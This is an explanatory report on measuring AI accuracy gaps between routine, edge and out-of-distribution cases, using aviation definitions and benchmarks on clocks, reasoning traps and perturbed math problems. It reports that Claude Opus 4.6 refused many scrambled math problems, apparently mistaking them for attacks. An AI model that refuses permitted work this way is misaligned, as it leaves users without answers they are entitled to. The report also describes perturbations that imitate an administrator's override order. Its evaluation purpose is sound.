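# Measuring AI accuracy on edge and out-of-distribution cases against routine cases

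## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

To measure AI accuracy on edge and out-of-distribution cases against routine cases, an evaluator tests the same system on ordinary inputs and on rare, extreme or unfamiliar ones, scores both sets of answers by the same rule, and compares the results. Many published accuracy figures pool all the cases, so a system that handles the common ones well can get a high overall score even if it gets a large share of the uncommon ones wrong.

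### Models, test sets and distributions

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. During training, developers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. A system is the model together with whatever surrounds it in use, such as instructions, tools and filters. Evaluators test either one with a test set, a collection of cases that each have a recorded correct answer. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule that many people share so that they can compare models. Accuracy, the simplest score, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases.

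If test questions leak into the training data, the accuracy score comes out too high. The score can also be off because some of the recorded answers are wrong. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks. The chart labels these rates "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty items among the 50 that a detection method ranked as most suspicious. If so, the rates for whole benchmarks are probably lower. Even without these errors, an accuracy figure measures something narrow. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), Angelina Wang of Cornell University says that benchmarks test specific tasks and knowledge well, but not the underlying capabilities.

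The source of the cases in a test set also determines how often each kind appears, and this pattern of frequencies is called the distribution. A twelve-hour clock can show 720 different times to the minute, and photographs of a station clock taken at random moments would show each of them about equally often. Pictures of watches for sale have a very different distribution. Sellers set the hands to 10:10 because buyers find it attractive, as Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains, and most of the watches in an image search show that time. A model trained on such pictures would have had many examples of 10:10 and very few of most other times.

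Something like this seems to have happened to image generators. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) describes a pilot in which 52 of them were prompted to draw three clocks at stated times. All three clocks were correct in 18% of the 152 readable images, and all three showed 10:10 in 41%. This is the result one would expect if the training pictures were the cause, but the pilot does not prove that they are.

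Roughly, a routine case is common in the system's intended use and well represented in its development data; an edge case is within the intended use but rare or extreme in at least one respect; and an out-of-distribution case comes from a different distribution than the training data.

### How the mix of cases moves the figure

A hypothetical system, System A, correctly answers 960 of 1,000 routine cases (96%) and 156 of 200 edge cases (78%). Its overall accuracy across these 1,200 cases is 93%.

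There is no answer until someone says how often edge cases occur. Overall accuracy is an average of the two figures, weighted by the share of each kind of case. If edge cases make up a share $p$ of the total, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1-p) \times 96 + p \times 78$$

in per cent. With 2% edge cases this gives $0.98 \times 96 + 0.02 \times 78 = 95.64$. With 20% it gives $0.80 \times 96 + 0.20 \times 78 = 92.4$. The system is exactly the same in both calculations, and only the stream of cases has changed.

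| Edge cases as a share of all cases | Overall accuracy of System A | Share of all its errors that fall on edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.64% | 10% |
| 16.7% | 93.0% | 52% |
| 20% | 92.4% | 58% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 85% |

Pooling both test sets gives the 16.7% row, since 200 of the 1,200 cases are edge cases. The 93.0% accuracy in that row depends on how many edge cases the evaluator happened to collect, and it would shift if they collected another hundred.

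A buyer cannot work backwards from overall accuracy to edge-case accuracy. Suppose the buyer knows only that a system scores 95.64% overall and that 2% of cases are edge cases. System A fits that description, but so does a system that gets 97.6% of routine cases right and every edge case wrong. At a 2% share, going from every edge case wrong to every edge case right adds only two percentage points to overall accuracy, and a small difference on routine cases can cancel that gain. A developer who works to raise the overall figure therefore has little reason to spend effort on edge cases. Getting all of them right would raise System A's overall accuracy only from 95.64% to 96.08%.

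### The coverage gap

The remedy is to report the two accuracies separately, along with the difference between them. The coverage gap is routine accuracy minus edge accuracy, in percentage points. For System A it is $96 - 78 = 18$ points. The weighted average then takes a shorter form:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{routine accuracy} - p \times \text{coverage gap}$$

The overall figure is therefore lower than routine accuracy by the gap between routine and edge-case accuracy times the share of edge cases, $p$. For System A at a 2% share, the difference is 0.36 points. Because the gap does not depend on $p$, an evaluator can measure it before anyone knows how common edge cases will be in use, and a user with a different mix of cases can put in their own $p$.

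The gap between accuracy on routine cases and accuracy on edge or out-of-distribution cases is also not enough on its own. A system that scores 60% on both has a gap of zero and may be useless, so reports should include both accuracies with the gap.

Below, "coverage gap" always means the difference between the two accuracies. Elsewhere, test engineers use the phrase for operating conditions that no test has covered, and statisticians use it when prediction sets (lists or ranges of candidate answers that should contain the truth, say, 90% of the time) contain the truth less often than intended.

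### What makes a metric operational

A metric is operational when a stranger could follow written instructions and get about the same number. For the coverage gap, the instructions need a rule for sorting cases into routine and edge, a rule for marking answers right or wrong, and enough detail about the data and settings to repeat the test.

The sorting rule is the easiest to neglect. Suppose a second evaluator reclassifies the 60 mildest of System A's 200 edge cases as routine, and System A had answered 57 of those 60 correctly. Edge accuracy falls to 99 out of 140, or 70.7%, while routine accuracy barely changes, to 1,017 out of 1,060, or 95.9%. The gap grows from 18 points to about 25, even though System A's answers are the same.

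Scoring rules can also change an accuracy figure. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that Molmo2-8B, a small model that takes both images and text, read clocks with 39.4% accuracy under a one-minute tolerance and 63.6% under a five-minute tolerance. Both figures are correct, but they differ by 24 points, so either one is incomplete without its tolerance.

A single accuracy figure also leaves out the settings used in the test. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) uses eye-test charts with 61 symbols each and defines accuracy as the share of symbols whose reported direction matches the chart's design. This rule leaves little room for interpretation, yet Claude, accessed through its API, scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a reduced one. Changing the reasoning mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6%. The prompt wording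 and reasoning mode are therefore part of the metric, and an evaluator who changes either between the routine set and the edge set can't attribute the gap in accuracy to the kind of case alone.

Full reproducibility requires a public test set, though, and a public test set can leak into the training of future models. The Decoder reports that ClockBench, a benchmark for reading analogue clocks, keeps its full test set private for this reason. It does publish sample code, a small dataset and its task rules. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* says that a model must decide whether a clock shows a valid time and, if it does, report the hours, minutes and whatever else the dial displays in a fixed format. Outsiders can therefore check the method but have to take the headline scores partly on trust. That seems reasonable, since a fully public test set may soon stop being a useful measure.

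### Clocks and hard science questions

ClockBench also provides a well-known example of uneven ability. Stanford HAI compares it with GPQA Diamond, a collection of graduate-level science questions on which the best model accuracy reached 93% in 2025, against 81.2% for expert human validators. ClockBench has 180 clock designs and 720 questions. The top model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 High, scored 50.6% (the Index's summary gives 50.1%), while people read about 90% of the clocks correctly. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with about one to three hours for the models.

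Those two results come from the best model on each test, which may not be the same model, so a comparison within a single model is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables. It scored 8.9% on ClockBench. Both tests require a model to interpret pictures, so a general inability to use images can't explain the gap.

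Newer models read clocks much more accurately. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%. A year later, the leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Sol Max at 66.7% and people at 90.7%, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The gap had narrowed quickly, from about 76 points to 24, but the best model still got one clock in three wrong, so Illingworth overstates the change when he writes that the gap "shut" once somebody made clock reading a benchmark.

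Accuracy on hard problems has risen too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model that came after GPT-5.6, claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Models still have trouble with some images other than clocks. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific images, the leading model in November 2026 was Gemini 4 Carbon with 64%. That figure matches the 103 of 161 tasks that the model got right in all three attempts, a harder standard than being right once.

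Comparing results on science questions and clock faces doesn't show a coverage gap, because a gap needs routine and edge cases of the same task. Whether a case is routine depends on how common it is in the system's use and how well the development data represent it, not on how familiar it is to people. A study by Fu and colleagues, which Stanford HAI summarises, provides closer evidence. After further training on 5,000 synthetic clock images, models improved on familiar clock styles but failed on real photographs and on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands.

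The most recent figures are a by-product of research on image generation. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) presents a method for generating pictures of clocks at a requested time, and uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the results. A picture passed if the reading put both hands within 6 degrees of the request, which is one minute for the minute hand. With GPT-5.6 as the reader, 71.8% of pictures passed for the 48 quarter-hour times and 50.7% for 48 other times. With Claude Opus 5, the pass rates were 63.1% and 46.7%.

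The pass rate alone doesn't show whether the generator drew the odd times badly or the two models read them badly. But the researchers also used a specialist clock-reading network, ItsAboutTime, and its pass rate barely changed, at 77.7% and 77.6%. If the drawings had got worse, its pass rate should have fallen too. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the general models' reading, though the human annotators read only quarter-hour clocks and nobody checked the others by eye.

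Of the 720 times a clock can show, 48 are quarter hours. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 only on those would report an accuracy of about 72%. If the 48 other times tested are representative of the remaining 672, the model would score about 52% on the same kind of pictures with all 720 times equally common.

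## What counts as a routine, an edge and an out-of-distribution case

Clock times are easy to sort because a time either falls on a quarter hour or it doesn't, but most tasks have no such clear dividing line. An X-ray or a landing approach can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in all the others, so the sorting rule needs exact definitions.

Aviation regulators have had to define these cases unusually precisely because they decide which conditions a developer must test. The most exact definitions are in the glossary of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tells developers what it expects to require of machine learning in safety-related systems.

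### Definitions from aviation

The glossary's terms for ordinary and unusual cases mostly depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which developers intend a machine-learning component to work. EASA adapted the idea from a standard on driving automation. An ODD lists operating parameters, such as visibility, with a range and a distribution for each. The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out processes for specifying both an ODD and the operational domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system should work.

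Suppose a company builds a camera system that finds the runway during a daylight approach. Its operational design domain (ODD) has four parameters, with invented numbers: visibility of at least 2 km, the sun between 0 and 70 degrees above the horizon, a runway between 18 and 60 metres wide, and ground that is bare or covered in snow.

An approach in 10 km visibility to a 45-metre runway, with the sun at 40 degrees and bare ground, is nominal. EASA defines nominal data as the points inside the ODD that remain after removing edge cases, corner cases, certain data errors and singular points (where a mathematical function is undefined or badly behaved).

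An edge case is rare on one parameter. If only 2% of approaches have the sun below 5 degrees, an approach with the sun at 3 degrees is an edge case. A corner case is rare on at least two parameters, such as a sun at 3 degrees and visibility of 2.2 km. If 3% of approaches have visibility that poor, and poor visibility is unrelated to low sun, the two occur together in 0.06% of approaches, or 6 in 10,000. EASA also uses the term "infeasible corner case" for a rare combination that the component is not intended to handle and that lies outside the operational design domain (ODD).

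An outlier is outside the range of at least one parameter. An approach in 1 km visibility is an outlier for this camera, but a unit error can hide it. If someone records the visibility as 3,281 feet and the software reads that number as metres, the approach appears to be well inside the ODD. EASA calls such a value an "inlier".

A novelty is harder to spot because it falls within every range that the ODD lists, so checking a case against the ODD won't reveal it. None of the four parameters in the runway camera's ODD covers the state of the lens. An approach with insects smeared across the lens can satisfy all four, yet the company would have excluded it if it had thought to add a parameter for lens cleanliness.

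Out-of-distribution data comes from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not it falls within the ODD. If the company took all its training pictures in summer, pictures of January approaches are out of distribution, even at an airport where such approaches are common and well within the ODD. EASA adds that data from a different time, environment or set of conditions is likely to be out of distribution. New pictures from the same summer distribution are only "out of sample", which means they were not used in training but resemble the pictures that were.

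This report's terms for the coverage gap differ slightly from EASA's. A routine case must be common in use and well represented in the development data, so a January approach can be nominal without being routine. Edge cases here include EASA's corner cases and values that are extreme but not rare. Outliers belong in neither test set, because the system isn't supposed to handle them.

### How rare is rare?

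EASA's definitions contain no threshold for "rarely", so the evaluator has to choose one. For a continuous parameter, the evaluator also has to group values into bands. Without bands, if instruments record the sun's height to a thousandth of a degree, almost every approach has a unique value and would count as an edge case under a literal reading.

The number of parameters matters too. Suppose the evaluator counts 5% of each parameter's distribution as rare, and the parameters are unrelated. With $n$ parameters, the share of cases that are rare on at least one of them is

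$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

The share of edge cases is about 19% with four parameters and 64% with twenty. A developer who describes the operating conditions in great detail would therefore classify most approaches as edge cases. With a 1% threshold, the share for twenty parameters falls to 18%. An evaluator should report the bands and the threshold along with the accuracy gap, because they determine which cases are in the edge set.

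The definitions also miss rare combinations of common values. At an airport with long winters, snow on the ground and a high sun may each be common but hardly ever occur together. The combination isn't an edge case or a corner case by EASA's wording, because neither value is rare by itself. A developer could make the range for the sun's height depend on ground cover, but that would put the combination outside the ODD. For measuring a coverage gap, it seems better to treat a rare combination as another way a case can be rare.

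These definitions come from Issue 02 of the concept paper, which EASA published on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August 2026. The announcement describes an extension to more AI techniques and more advanced automation, and it mentions no change to the glossary. EASA (2026) still called the new issue "proposed" in a paper for a conference that September. EASA's rulemaking plan is also based on Issue 02 (*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*), and that work led to a first regulatory proposal in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). Issue 02 is therefore the version to cite for now, but anyone who copies its definitions into a contract should check them against the final Issue 03.

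### Five things people mean by "edge"

People may call a case an "edge case" because it is rare, extreme, unfamiliar to the model, difficult, or damaging to get wrong. These properties often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others. The runway camera can illustrate each one.

| Property | What it depends on | A case with this property alone |
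|---|---|---|
| Rare | How often such cases come up in use | A runway 37 metres wide, when nearly all are 30 or 45. The width is mid-range, and the company has many pictures of it from its own test airfield. |
| Extreme | The range in the ODD | A runway 60 metres wide, the widest allowed, at a hub that accounts for a fifth of all approaches. |
| Unfamiliar | The training data | Pictures from a new camera with slightly different colours, now on half the fleet, which the model reads without trouble. |
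| Difficult | How often the model is wrong | The far end of the runway, a blur in almost every picture. The model often misplaces it, but the pilot doesn't use that output. |
| Costly | What happens after an error | An ordinary approach with 180 passengers on board. The picture would be the same on an empty flight. |

An evaluator can establish whether a case is rare, extreme or unfamiliar before the system answers it, but difficulty is what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose an evaluator labels every case System A got wrong as an edge case. System A made 84 errors on its 1,200 cases, so its edge accuracy becomes 0%, its routine accuracy 100% and its coverage gap 100 points. Any system with at least one right and one wrong answer would get the same result, so the result is uninformative. The consequences of an error matter too, but they belong to the later decision about whether to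 rely on the system.

An evaluator could also take nearly the opposite approach, and build difficulty and cost into the definition by picking out corner cases according to their expected loss, weighted by relevance. Loss is a number for how wrong an output is, and relevance is a weight for how much the case matters in the application. A case $x$ is then a corner case if

$$r(x) \times \mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] > t$$

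where $r$ is relevance, $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ is the expected loss and $t$ is a threshold. Suppose the camera misplaces the far end of the runway badly, with an expected loss of 0.8, but that output has a relevance of only 0.1. The product is 0.08. A smaller error in locating the near end, with an expected loss of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9, gives 0.27. With a threshold of 0.2, only the near-end error makes a corner case.

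This is useful to a developer deciding where to collect more data, because it ignores harmless oddities such as the 37-metre runway and catches common situations that matter and that the model handles badly. But it is a poor basis for a coverage gap. The loss depends on the model, so two models would have different corner cases, and retraining a model would change its set. A rare case that the model learns to handle would also drop out of the set, so edge accuracy could stay low however much the model improved. The relevance weights are also judgements that another evaluator may not share.

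### A rare disease and a second hospital

Wilson's disease is a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. Many doctors never see a case, but medical textbooks describe it well. For a language model used in a clinic, a patient with this disease is an edge case because such patients rarely come up in use. The model's training text probably included descriptions of the disease, though. A textbook may give a rare disease as many pages as a common one, so the disease can appear much more often in the training text than among patients.

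The form of the test cases matters as much as the disease. A textbook lists the classic signs together, while a real patient's notes may record a tremor in one year and an abnormal blood test in another. An edge set made of textbook descriptions could be closer to the training data than a routine set made of patient notes, and the accuracy gap between the two sets might be close to zero or even negative. An evaluator who wants the gap to show the effect of rarity should take both sets from patient notes. For a model trained only on one hospital's images, by contrast, the same disease would be both rare and unfamiliar.

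An ordinary chest X-ray from a second hospital is the reverse situation. Neither the patient nor the image is rare, and if the system serves both hospitals, half of its cases might look like this. But if all the training images came from the first hospital, the X-ray comes from a different environment and is likely to be out of distribution by EASA's definition. It might not be, because two hospitals with the same machines and similar patients may produce nearly identical data.

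The same X-ray can also change category with the wording of the ODD:

- If the ODD covers both hospitals, the X-ray is nominal, and it belongs in an out-of-distribution test set.
- If the ODD is limited to the first hospital's machines, it is an outlier, and testing it tells the user about a use that the developer never intended.
- If the ODD has no parameter for the type of machine, and the second hospital's machines turn out to be ones that the developer would have excluded, it is a novelty.

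Calling such X-rays "edge cases" also misleads readers about how common they are. A user who sees "edge accuracy 78%" will probably assume that the figure applies to a few per cent of cases. If it applies to half of them, System A's overall accuracy is 87%.

### Walking to the car wash

Should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, since the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The person who posted it had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

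Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, then tried it on 53 models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered correctly on a single run, and only 5 did so in all ten runs of a second test. A polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said "drive". More than a quarter got it wrong, at least when they had two buttons and no reason to think for long.

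A more controlled experiment suggests that the distance to the car wash misleads the models. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) put the car 100 metres from the car wash, used several phrasings, and included two other scenarios in which an unstated condition decides the answer. Six of the seven models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the person's goal, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller and inconsistent effects. Distance should make no difference to someone who understands that the car must be there, but when it was varied, all seven models' inclination to walk followed much the same curve as in a control question.

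GPT-OSS-120B was the exception among the seven models, preferring driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. In Wunderlich's test, the same model said "drive" in only one of ten runs. The difference may come from the method, since the experiment compared how strongly a model leaned towards each answer, while Wunderlich asked for a choice with written reasons. Anyone who calls a single question difficult for a model should therefore say how the evaluator asked it.

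*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,145 requests that are physically or practically impossible but include numbers that prompt a calculation, such as a plan that requires carrying water in a slotted spoon. Of 12 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the requests, and eight did so in less than 30%. To test whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, the researchers took responses in which a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Four models then gave a sound answer in over 90% of these cases.

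Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the wording suppresses it. This is convincing for the responses they retested, but not very surprising, because the models had already noticed the problem the first time. They did not retest the responses in which a model never noticed the problem, which were the more common failure for most of the 12 models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed to notice it in 59.7% of requests and noticed it but complied in 16.1%. The percentages are also weak evidence about everyday use, since the researchers picked requests that made a strong model fail.

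The car-wash question is therefore difficult but not clearly unfamiliar. It also isn't extreme, and a wrong answer would do little harm. Whether it is rare depends on the parameters of the ODD. Advice about short trips is an ordinary request, so an ODD with parameters for topic, language and question length would make the case nominal. If the question is also well represented in the development data, it belongs in the routine set, and wrong answers should lower routine accuracy. An evaluator could instead add a parameter for whether an unstated condition reverses the obvious answer. Such questions are presumably rare, so the car-wash question would become an edge case. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results.

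### Requests with no agreed answer

All the cases so far have a correct answer. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "edge" for requests that shouldn't get a single confident answer. A request is at the edge, however common it is, if its objectives conflict, if people with a legitimate stake disagree about what a good answer is, or if it leaves out information that a responsible answer needs.

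The EdgeBench pilot has 91 invented prompts: 34 with conflicting objectives, 38 with disagreement and 19 with missing information. Four models answered all of them, giving 364 responses. Two other models took turns judging whether each response followed a suitable process, such as asking for clarification or setting out the trade-off. Only 13.7% of the responses did, or 27.2% including those that followed the process in part.

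Accuracy in the usual sense is undefined for the prompts with disagreement. One of them concerns a support chatbot that can have only one default tone. Some users find gentle language patronising, and distressed users find blunt language unsafe, so an evaluator can't mark either tone as correct. But some of the 91 prompts do have a right response. One asks for a customer email with the "go-live" date of a product whose timeline has separate dates for technical access and public launch. The model should ask which date the writer means or leave a placeholder, and an evaluator can count how often it does so.

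Scoring the process can also be repeatable. Three researchers labelled 50 of the responses separately and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge models matched the human majority on 84% of the responses, but on only 71.4% of those with missing information, where they scored definite answers with a caveat too highly. High agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that the rubric is right. For example, one response used the gentle tone, explained the risk to distressed users and acknowledged that others might dislike it. It received only partial credit because it offered no way to override the default, though a sensible product manager might well have been satisfied with it.

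The 13.7% comes from a rubric that grades process, so it is not an edge accuracy and cannot meaningfully be subtracted from a routine accuracy. If System A gets 96% of its routine cases right by an answer key, the 82-point difference is between two kinds of score. To measure a gap, Bao and colleagues would have had to apply their rubric to ordinary requests too, where the right process is often just to answer and a model that always asks for clarification would lose marks. They present the pilot as a demonstration and built it to concentrate failures, so this limits how the result can be used but is not a flaw in the pilot.

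### Does "out of distribution" still mean anything?

EASA's definition suits a developer who has the training set at hand. Issue 02 applies to machine learning in general, but EASA left large language models for later issues. The definition is hard to apply to these models because their training data is vast and most developers don't disclose it. Without that data, an outsider can't compare a test case with the training distribution.

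Disclosing the training data would not be enough to settle which cases are out of distribution. A large share of the public web covers almost every topic, so hardly any subject is entirely new to a model trained on it. Training also has several stages, typically a long one on general text and shorter ones on selected examples and feedback, and a case can be typical of one stage and absent from another. A model's defenders can explain away a failure by saying that the case must have been out of distribution, and its critics can explain away a success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data. Nobody can check either claim while the data stays secret.

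One response is to measure how similar each test case is to known data. Some developers publish their training text, and for other models an evaluator can use a large public collection as a stand-in. The evaluator scores each test case by its closeness to the nearest text in the collection, then checks whether accuracy falls as the cases get further away. This gives a scale instead of a yes-or-no label, but the result depends on the similarity measure. A simple one is the Jaccard similarity, the number of different items two texts share divided by the number of different items in both together. Wu and colleagues used it on characters to remove near-duplicates, but it also works on words. For example, the original car-wash question can be compared with "I want to buy some bread. The bakery is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The two questions share 12 of their 19 different words, a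 similarity of 0.63, yet the sensible answers are opposite. Measures based on meaning would do better than counting words, but they could still place the two questions close together. A model may fail on the car-wash question because it resembles so many questions to which "walk" is the right answer.

Another reply is to test on material newer than the model. A question written after training ended can't have been in the training data, which rules out a memorised answer. But a new question isn't necessarily unfamiliar, because next year's exam paper usually looks a lot like last year's. The test also expires once its questions and answers can enter the training data of later models. The post about the car wash drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, and models trained since then may well have had the answer in their training data.

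An evaluator can also define the shift against the users' cases and leave the training data out of the comparison. The second hospital doesn't need to know what data a model was trained on. It can compare its own X-rays with the ones in the developer's published test by looking at the machines used, the patients' ages and the share of pictures taken at the bedside. If these differ, the published accuracy may not carry over, and the hospital can measure the difference in accuracy with a sample of its own. This method doesn't explain the result, however. A small gap in accuracy could mean that the model performs well under new conditions, or that its training data already included similar X-rays.

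This trade-off is usually acceptable for a user, who needs to know how well the system will work on the cases at hand more than why. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can generalise needs an open training set or something close to it. In both situations, the evaluator needs to name the distribution, as in "out of distribution relative to the developer's 2025 test set", so that others can check the claim.

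## How edge-case test sets are built, and how the method shapes the score

Edge cases are hard to collect because they are rare. If 2% of System A's cases are edge cases, finding 200 of them by random sampling means collecting and labeling about 10,000 cases. Instead of sampling at random, most evaluators alter routine items, collect new items from another time or place, keep the items that models get wrong, or rank items by rarity or size and test the most extreme ones. The same system can have a large coverage gap with one method and almost none with another.

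### Altered copies of routine items

An evaluator makes an altered copy by changing something in a routine item with a known answer, working out the new answer, and checking that the item still makes sense. The evaluator then gives the model both versions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a range of values, and extra conditions kept the answers sensible, for example by making a division come out whole. They confirmed that the original values still gave the original answer, generated 50 copies from each template, and read ten of each 50.

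Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on copies of the 100 original questions with the names and numbers changed. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the originals to 79.1% on the copies, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer. All of these models are now old.

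The larger drops in accuracy came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding clauses like this lowered o1-preview's accuracy from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so it would help to know how many pupils make the same mistake.

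Changing a problem's numbers or adding an irrelevant clause doesn't change the method needed to solve it. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues also included problems altered so that the original method fails. Twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They wrote a simple version of each problem, which the same method solves, and a hard version, which needs a different one. Both versions had to stay close to the original wording and have a new answer.

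One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. The hard version gives the three a speaking order and adds the condition that the first speaker sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36.

| Model | Originals | Simple copies | Hard copies |
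|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The headline drop of 16.5 points for o1-mini is the difference between its scores on the simple and hard copies. Its drop from the original problems to the hard copies is 15.8 points. The hard copies were designed to be more difficult, so part of either drop would occur even in a model that had never seen a problem of this kind.

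### Why pairs help

The two versions of a problem share a topic, a style and a scoring rule, so the accuracy gap between them depends much less on which problems the evaluator picked. If the routine set were all arithmetic and the edge set all geometry, a gap might only mean that the model is worse at geometry. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) uses paired versions of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The researchers added a red herring to a task without changing its answer and compared results on the two versions, which separates the red herring's effect from the task's difficulty and the model's ability.

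Pairs also show which items changed. Suppose an evaluator alters 200 of System A's routine cases, and the system gets 192 of the originals right (96%) and 156 of the copies (78%). Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the original is right, $c$ the number in which only the copy is right, and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Here $b - c$ is 36. System A may have lost 36 items and gained none, or lost 44 and gained all 8 that it originally got wrong.

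A model's average score can stay the same even when the set of problems it solves changes. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid a number in each problem, supplied the original answer, and asked for the hidden number. For example, a problem asking for the total seats on 12 buses with 40 seats each would become one that gives the total of 480 and asks for the number of buses. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.0% on both the original and reversed versions of one benchmark. On that benchmark, several Qwen models failed the reversed versions of a noticeable share of the problems they had originally solved, and solved the reversed versions of others they had originally failed.

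The direction of the change also varied. After the reversal, Nemotron-32B fell from 71.3% to 43.8% on a benchmark that mixes arithmetic with common sense. But Gemma3-12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on a set of competition problems, so reversing a hard problem can evidently make it easier.

Generating more copies from each template improves precision only to a limited extent. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of three models fell by 4.6, 0.7 and 1.8 points on GSM8K problems redrawn from 100 templates. Drawing more copies would not add templates, and if those 100 are unusual, the copies will be too.

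### Newer models and stranger alterations

Some of the strongest 2026 models still do well on problems whose text has been bizarrely altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or alternating the words of two problems. A program could undo every change exactly, and where the text needed decoding, the prompt explained how. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

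Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52% lower, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack. A refusal still fails someone who needs the answer, but it has little to do with mathematics, so evaluators should count refusals and wrong answers separately.

Altering a problem can also add a separate task, which is the main bias of this method. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked horizontally through a grid and 65% when it snaked vertically. The mathematics was the same, so the 34-point difference must come from reading the grid. Some open models did much worse, with an average drop of 53% for Nemotron-7B. But the researchers marked an answer wrong if it ran past the length limit, so a model that reached the limit while unscrambling the text would be counted as unable to solve the problem.

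Even when average accuracy drops only slightly, accuracy on individual problems can drop sharply. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists one problem on which GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, and another on which Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were introduced. The organisers present these as examples, so we can't infer from them how common such problems are.

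The size of an accuracy gap depends on how strongly the evaluator alters the items, and there is no natural strength to choose. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) therefore uses five levels for each of seven kinds of alteration, such as paraphrase, typing noise and padding. Its 4,473 tests are built from the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. For most kinds of alteration, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, because a language model asked for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one.

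Golsefid summarises each family by its collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline. System A, with a baseline of 96%, would collapse at the first level where it scored below 76.8%. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled changes to wording and layout well, but all four collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

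Scores on altered questions depend on what the answer key counts as correct. The strongest conflicting instructions imitate an administrator's order to override the task, but the key still expects the original answer. A model that obeys the order is marked wrong, though it may be able to do the arithmetic and have misjudged only whom to obey. Each altered question needs an answer that most people would accept as right, which some alterations make impossible.

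### Memorised answers or weak reasoning?

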